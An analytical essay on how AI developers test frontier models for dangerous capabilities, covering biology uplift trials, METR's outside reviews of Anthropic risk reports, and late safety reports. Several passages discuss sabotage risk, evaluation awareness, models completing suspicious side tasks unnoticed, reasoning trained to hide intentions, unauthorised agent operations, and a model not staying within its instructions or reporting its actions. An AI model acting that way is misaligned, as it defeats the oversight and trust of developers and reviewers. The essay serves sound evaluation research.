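His other arguments are weaker. On all five questions, experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 more often than those without it. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people answered all five questions, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, all five results would lean in that group's favour. He also points to one question on which 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large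 in favour of the GPT-4 group would occur about 17% of the time.

A significant result would not have settled the matter anyway, because OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

In the same month, the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which 15 teams of three played attackers planning an attack in one of four scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two models from summer 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the scores by taking the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore gets 3, rather than the average of 5, because an attack needs both.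 The researchers found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

A study with four teams in its comparison group was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and such differences can hide a real effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the published conclusion that models do not increase the risk of an attack might be overstated, because the study examined only planning. In another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models had improved by then. But an example of good guidance does not show how often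 people succeed with it, or whether they would have succeeded without it.

### Anthropic's planning trial

To test Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants were contractors from two outside companies. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

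| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if the ratio reached 5 or the score itself reached 80%. It attributed these figures to its threat analysis but did not show how it had derived them. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, and the threshold of 5 was impossible to reach. A score of 80% was possible and would have meant a ratio of 3.2. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's threshold "absurd", and the arithmetic supports him on the figure of 5, though less clearly on the others.

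Any threshold expressed as a ratio has the weakness that the result depends heavily on how the comparison group does. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans written with Opus 4 would have put the model over the 2.8 threshold. With about nine people in a group, a three-point difference could easily arise by chance. Anthropic considered Opus 4's result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Sonnet 4 was much further from the threshold, although Anthropic had tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released.

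It is also unclear how much a higher-scoring plan would help an attack. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and a single one can make an attack fail, however good the rest of the plan is. Anthropic regarded written trials as much weaker evidence than real work, and argued that applying a similar threshold to them was therefore cautious. This is reasonable if models help people more with writing plans than with carrying them out, but in May 2025 there was very little evidence on whether they do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024, in which eight people did basic tasks. The trial found no sign that Claude helped, but the people without Claude did surprisingly well too.

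### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were told the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

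Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 in one group could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, funded the trial. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

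The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The difference in the first row is one person, so it is no evidence that models hurt. It is also weak evidence that they don't help, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant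 about 12% of the participants with models finishing.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that novices with AI assistance succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the one in the table but comes from a separate calculation.) The lower end would mean that AI makes novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps because wrong answers waste time. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

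An effect of 1.42 on each task could compound over a long project. If AI models helped equally and independently with three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.9 times as high (1.42³). The data do not show such compounding. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 7 in 100 novices can complete the sequence with the internet alone, the interval implies that between 5 and 16 could do so with an AI model. Policymakers might well react differently to 5 than to 16, and the trial was too imprecise to determine which is closer to the truth.

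Models helped most clearly with partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. That group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the group without models. Models seem to have helped people get started and get further, so people using them might have completed more tasks in a longer trial.

### Expert scores and novice results

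The models in the trial had done very well on written tests. Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor both beat the average expert score of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 equalled or beat the human baseline in three of the four groups of questions Anthropic used. One of those groups was about molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), which was also one of the laboratory tasks in the trial. In that task, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Its final step was the only one of the 22 at which the internet group did better. Participants could choose among many models, so the errors were not necessarily Opus 4's. Still, if models pass a test at expert level but often make mistakes when a beginner needs the same skill, that is a reason to doubt the test.

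*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) helps to locate the gap. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. So models can help novices a great deal when the result is an answer on a screen. The whole 95% interval lies above the interval for a typical laboratory task, though barely. The comparison is rough because one trial measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks, but the difference is too large to ignore.

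In Zhang's trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Novices lose some of a model's ability because they have to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer, and they seem to lose more when they apply the answer in a laboratory. Benchmark scores don't account for either loss.

This evidence may mean that written tests overstate the danger from novices. Experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to do something. The people who used models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants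 without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial may instead have understated the danger. It was too small to reliably detect a difference at the success rates it got, and its participants may not have used the models well. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. A determined attacker could practise for longer or build better software around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, where models might help more or less than they did here.

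Both readings can be partly right, as Hong and colleagues say. The results show that a model that answers benchmark questions like an expert can't be assumed to make a novice perform like one. They are less useful for deciding how much to discount an expert-level score. The laboratory results also complicate the usual defence of high scores, that novices lack hands-on skills no model can supply. More than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which was supposed to depend on such skills.

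### Trials with newer models

By 2026 all the models in the laboratory trial were out of date. Anthropic has since run trials in which people used much stronger models, including Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on that model, participants in a written virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with its help, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol without critical errors. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, more than two and a half times the expert average.

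The two measures did not always improve together. People made more critical errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. That may be chance, or Opus 4.6 may have been less useful for this task. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same summary, describes a trial on catastrophic scenarios. Graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and realistic to carry out.

People still made critical errors in these trials even with a much stronger model, which makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 results as out of date. However, because the trials tested written plans, they can show that the plans are improving but not whether novices in a laboratory would now finish at a much higher rate than the 5.2% seen in 2025.

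### False alarms

An evaluation can fail by clearing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one. Critics of the developers mostly look for the first kind. In all three tests that Stein-Perlman rescored, a developer had reported too low a score, and Marcus objected that OpenAI had explained away a real effect. This emphasis is reasonable because a missed danger could kill many people, while a false alarm usually wastes money and causes inconvenience. But measuring how accurate the tests are requires counting both kinds of failure.

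False alarms also make every alarm weaker evidence of danger. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models were over the threshold. A test that catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless ones is useful, because 69% of the flagged models are dangerous. If the test is so easy that it flags 480 harmless models instead of 80, that share falls to 27%, not much above the 20% before any testing. An expert-level score on a written biology test may now be similarly weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

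The laboratory trial therefore gives some support to verdicts that looked badly argued in spring 2025. OpenAI had cleared o3 and Google had cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both models had matched or beaten experts on several tests. In the laboratory, novices who could use these models, and stronger ones, did not do dramatically better. This makes the verdicts more likely to have been right, but it doesn't make the arguments for them any better, because neither company had evidence of this kind when it published them. The trial also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards to Opus 4. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the danger out, and the trial can't rule it out either, because it would miss a doubling of the odds two times in three.

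Even a precise estimate would not always have shown whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful" help to a novice, and the company had not said whether making success 1.4 times as likely would count. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 allows a rough check. The whole interval for a typical laboratory task lies below that limit, but its upper end comes within 0.2 of it, and the estimate covers single tasks in a supplied laboratory rather than the whole process of producing a weapon.

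## What outside reviewers found when they saw unpublished evidence

Developers also base their verdicts on evidence they don't publish. A few outside bodies have seen part of that evidence under agreements with the companies. METR wrote most of the published reviews, and the most detailed ones concern Anthropic.

For each major claim in a risk report, METR asks whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. METR calls a problem significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it would make METR reject the report's main conclusion. None of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports lists a critical problem.

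### The case on automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

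Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so, and inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

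Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some details of how it followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the survey that readers of the public report could not have seen.

The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Even 16 answers in that box would therefore not be enough to support a claim of very low risk. The wording also favoured a negative answer. Anthropic named the survey after the threshold it was meant to help rule in or out, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the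 next three months. METR considered the wording a minor problem and the coarse answer options a significant one.

Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. It found no reason to suspect strong pressure but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only on the answers that implied more risk can bias the result even without pressure. If the question led five people to overstate the model's ability, it may have led others to understate it, and Anthropic did not go back to them.

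One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the reply as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer the question. One reply makes little difference to a survey this weak, but the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published two months earlier, states that all five changed their answers to negative ones, which shows that even a reviewer with inside access could miss the error.

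The question was too narrow, so a better survey would not have completed the argument. A model could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction of the research. It would not have fully automated AI research, but it might greatly speed up progress, and METR argues that this could lead to the same dangers. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It thinks the assumption is probably correct, but lacks the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check it.

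| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, according to METR | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

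METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating much of any dangerous field. Anthropic had also sent METR unpublished benchmark results, examples of the model's mistakes and data on how Anthropic staff used it. METR considered this material meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough to support the conclusion without the outside evidence.

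The months of public use show that the conclusion was probably true, but they came after the release, so they could not have justified it. A developer deciding whether to release its next model will not have such evidence for that model. The review also does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

### What changed between the two versions

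METR completed two versions of this review on 27 April 2026 and published them on 8 May. The original assesses the risk report as Anthropic wrote it, and the updated one assumes Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR recommends that readers use the original.

METR dropped two complaints in its updated review. The significant one was about the miscounted answer, which METR expected Anthropic to correct. The minor one was that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to software and tools that the survey question assumed, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. After these changes, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

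The updated review made almost the same objections to the reasoning and still found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's expected corrections to its description of the survey would not make the survey itself more informative. Readers of the review's main text would learn that one person had never directly answered, but they would have to read the appendix to learn that METR had called Anthropic's summary inaccurate.

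For future surveys, METR recommends recruiting more participants, wording questions neutrally, and either adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage. It also wants Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model. Outside the survey, Anthropic could track measures such as its spending on AI research and the efficiency of its algorithms, which might give earlier warning.

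### Two reviews of sabotage reports

METR has also reviewed two reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. Anthropic's case depends partly on the model's intentions and partly on limits to its abilities, so it raises some of the same problems as a dangerous-capability evaluation.

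For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence that Claude Opus 4 was below Anthropic's autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of assumptions that the review would depend on. OpenAI had answered a similar list for GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

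The checklist uncovered a mistake at Anthropic. One question was how much pressure training had put on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reviewers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which a model may stop revealing if it is trained to make the reasoning look good. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently had not known this, so an outsider could not have learned it by asking for the company's existing documents.

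METR had less success checking the answers independently. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to take many claims on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the review.

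Anthropic revised the report over about two months. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic therefore seems to have taken much of the criticism seriously, but readers of the published review will get a better impression of the company's first draft than METR had.

In the second sabotage review, from March 2026, METR had two main objections to the case for Opus 4.6. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's behaviour, and there was very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees for that limit, but METR thought it was still possible to build tests that would set one. Anthropic revised this report as well, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor issues.

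Anthropic also told METR privately that one of Anthropic's published experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and it had probably overstated the model's skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

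| Review | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is very low | Rigorous enough overall to support the conclusion |
| March 2026, sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Agrees that it is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak; METR would be less confident without weeks of public use |
| May 2026, automated research, Opus 4.6 | Agrees that it is very low | Inadequate |

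METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time but became less satisfied with the evidence, perhaps because the models had improved. Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks, so a rough argument was enough to show that it could not do much damage. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic needed better tests and had fewer that still worked. But the third review concerns a different danger from the first two, so the table is only weak evidence of a trend.

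### OpenAI's tests of its open-weight models

METR's review for OpenAI was narrower and took place before the release of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, and anyone who did could retrain it. OpenAI therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not test the model. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper on the experiments, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR's recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests and be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model. It also excluded actors with more resources than the attackers it had in mind, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively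 for its own work and then published the result.

METR made 17 recommendations:

| Subject | Recommended | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

By this count, OpenAI carried out 8 of METR's recommendations, while OpenAI says it carried out 9. The difference may be a further recommendation that METR describes as partly addressed. OpenAI accepted most of the advice on getting better performance from the model, but added few of the tests METR wanted.

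Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it seemed likely to matter most in deciding whether a later model was "High". METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, to make the retrained model's training more similar to the test.

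METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in the public reports. The risk of informing attackers hardly explains the omission here, because METR was under a nondisclosure agreement. METR suggests that developers could at least share their thresholds with outside reviewers before running the tests.

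### GPT-5.5's safeguards

Outside testers can also find a problem and then be unable to confirm that the developer has solved it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Releasing it to the public was therefore safe only if its safeguards against misuse worked. The institute found a serious weakness in those safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that outside testers it engaged confirmed the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. The institute could not properly test the final version itself.

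Transformer slightly overstates its case when it concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for the model's safety, because OpenAI cites outside testers, though the institute did not check their work. Transformer does accept that the new safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI can monitor requests and ban accounts. The institute's finding was useful because it led to a correction. But OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute tested them, so the test is not evidence that the released version was safe.

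### What companies control

Companies usually let reviewers see private material on the condition that they can check the review before publication. Their powers have differed from one review to the next:

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | Effect that METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Review and approval | Removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper |
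| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Review, informally understood to cover only confidential information | None |
| Anthropic sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Reworded one minor issue |
| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | None |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No approval of the report, but control over the company's own private information | Removed some supporting details |

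The edits METR describes were small, and it says none changed its conclusions. OpenAI requested one of them, which concerned the missing criteria for a "High" rating, the point on which METR was least satisfied. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

Anthropic never used its veto on the two reviews in 2026, but a veto can influence a reviewer without being used. METR reduced this risk by getting permission to say publicly that the reviews were under way. If Anthropic had blocked one, people would have known that it was missing.

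For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published an industry report containing only the private information the companies agreed to disclose. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make them very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

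In exchange, METR agreed not to name any company that left the pilot before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether only four companies took part or more began and some left. If the companies with the worst monitoring had dropped out, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was. Companies could also have METR remove or anonymize private information, and METR disclosed these changes only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

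METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It rarely contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant. A reader commented under the announcement that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

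METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than a paid auditor. According to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access to models, and free use of them, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR also needs that access for its other research, so a company could hurt it by withdrawing access.

Short deadlines also limit outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers in a hurry can't easily build new tests, fix faulty ones or repeat surprising results, so they may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Limited contact with a developer can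 narrow what testers assess. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it left out the general risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper cooperation with the company.

### The most open company gets the most criticism

All three of METR's reviews of developers' risk reports concern Anthropic. The company had written out its arguments, given METR private documents and let METR publish its objections. Nobody has published a comparable review of another developer's argument about automated research, so METR's criticism is not evidence that Anthropic's argument was worse than its competitors'. The *Frontier Risk Report* covers four companies but was written to avoid such comparisons.

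Outside review gives companies a reason to share less, because reviewers can't find fault with a detailed argument that a company hasn't published. Judging companies by the number of problems outsiders have found in their work would reward those that don't allow outside review.

Anthropic's openness also varies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's oversight trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not, and recommends that it do so next time. An outside review would have been more useful for the August report than for the February one because the August report covered stronger models.

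### Proposals for fuller audits

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make these arrangements easier to compare. At the first, testers can question the model and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. At the second, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings, along with substantial information, for example about the developer's own results. At the third, they can examine and retrain the model freely and get comprehensive information. They match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues recognise that more access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but think safeguards from other industries can deal with both.

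*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would choose their own criteria and examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, showing the public how far the auditors had relied on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

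Several of their recommendations would address problems in the reviews described above. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor, and auditors would have to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an industry job. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding remained valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. A review of GPT-5.5's safeguards, for instance, would lapse when OpenAI changed them. An accreditation scheme would certify auditors, and an independent body modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors could withdraw their accreditation.

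Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do more business if companies adopted it. They also know from experience which terms hinder outside evaluation. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) mentions an existing standard, AEF-1, which METR staff contributed to and which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A standard helps only if companies accept it, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to do so by requiring audits when they buy AI systems.

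## Whether tests were run and published as promised

Audits, rescored tests and outside reviews all start from something a developer has published or handed over, so they reveal little about tests the developer skipped, rushed or ran on a different model. Developers have also made promises about their testing. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than any then available, with the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations. At Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to be open about how they applied their safety frameworks. Those frameworks contain further promises about when a company will test and what it will do with the results.

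### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But members of the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, so the release was not the kind of limited trial that can be a sensible way to find problems before a wide release. Calling it experimental did not limit what a malicious user could do with it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

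OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a model report, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This is a better excuse than Google's, because OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a long report two days later, and a model that is weaker than a tested one in every relevant respect adds little danger. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models, and readers had no test results to check that decision against.

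xAI could not have used that excuse for Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent model in the world. It released the model on 9 July 2025 and published a report on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had in fact run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI was also late with its safety framework. It had published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but the revision did not appear until August.

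If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran its tests but failed to report them on time. An outsider can't easily distinguish that from failing to run them before release. A report published after the release doesn't by itself show that the developer had the results when it decided to release the model, and few reports date each test. The delay also matters most for the models that look most dangerous, because users have the model for weeks before anyone outside the company can object to the developer's reasoning.

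### Testing time, and the version tested

The best-known allegation of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Lawyers for a ChatGPT user allege in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled his safety team and "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". A plaintiff's complaint is weak evidence, but the Washington Post had reported much of this in July 2024, based on interviews with people at the company. A member of the team responsible for dangerous-capability evaluations told the newspaper that one week had been enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

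In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Automation can make up for some of the lost time. As an invented example, suppose testers take nine weeks on average to find a certain dangerous ability, and the chance of finding it is the same in every week of work. The chance that they find it within *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−*t*/9), which is 94% for 26 weeks and 11% for one week. If automation makes them five times as fast, one week gives them a 43% chance. This calculation applies to open-ended probing, where someone has to think of the right thing to try, but not to a fixed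 set of questions, which a computer can run overnight. Short deadlines therefore weaken open-ended probing the most, and companies cite that evidence when their benchmark scores look bad.

OpenAI sometimes lets a test result stop a release. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what it had done. The decision concerned the model's conduct rather than a dangerous capability, but it was costly, which suggests that OpenAI does not treat testing as a formality.

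Speed also affects which version of a model the testers see. Training continues until shortly before release, so a test that takes weeks has to start on an earlier version. Anthropic had this problem with its planning trial for Claude Sonnet 4, and Britain's AI Security Institute had it with GPT-5.5's safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions, and quoted a former employee who called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to the ones it released. That may be true, and a developer can check it by running the quick benchmarks on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. If the scores match, a slow trial on the earlier version probably still applies.

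A model can also be used under different conditions from those in which it was tested. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that developers run their strongest models internally with key safeguards switched off, so the evaluations they publish before a release may not represent how people have been using the model. He told reporters this at a briefing and gave no measurements, but it is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 about their own test environments.

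### The lapses Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that a review of its first year under the policy found "a small number of instances" where it fell short of its testing rules. The company finished one set of evaluations three days late. It replaced some provisional tests with others, and the policy did not make clear how or where to record such changes. It also did not use some standard elicitation techniques that might have raised its models' scores slightly.

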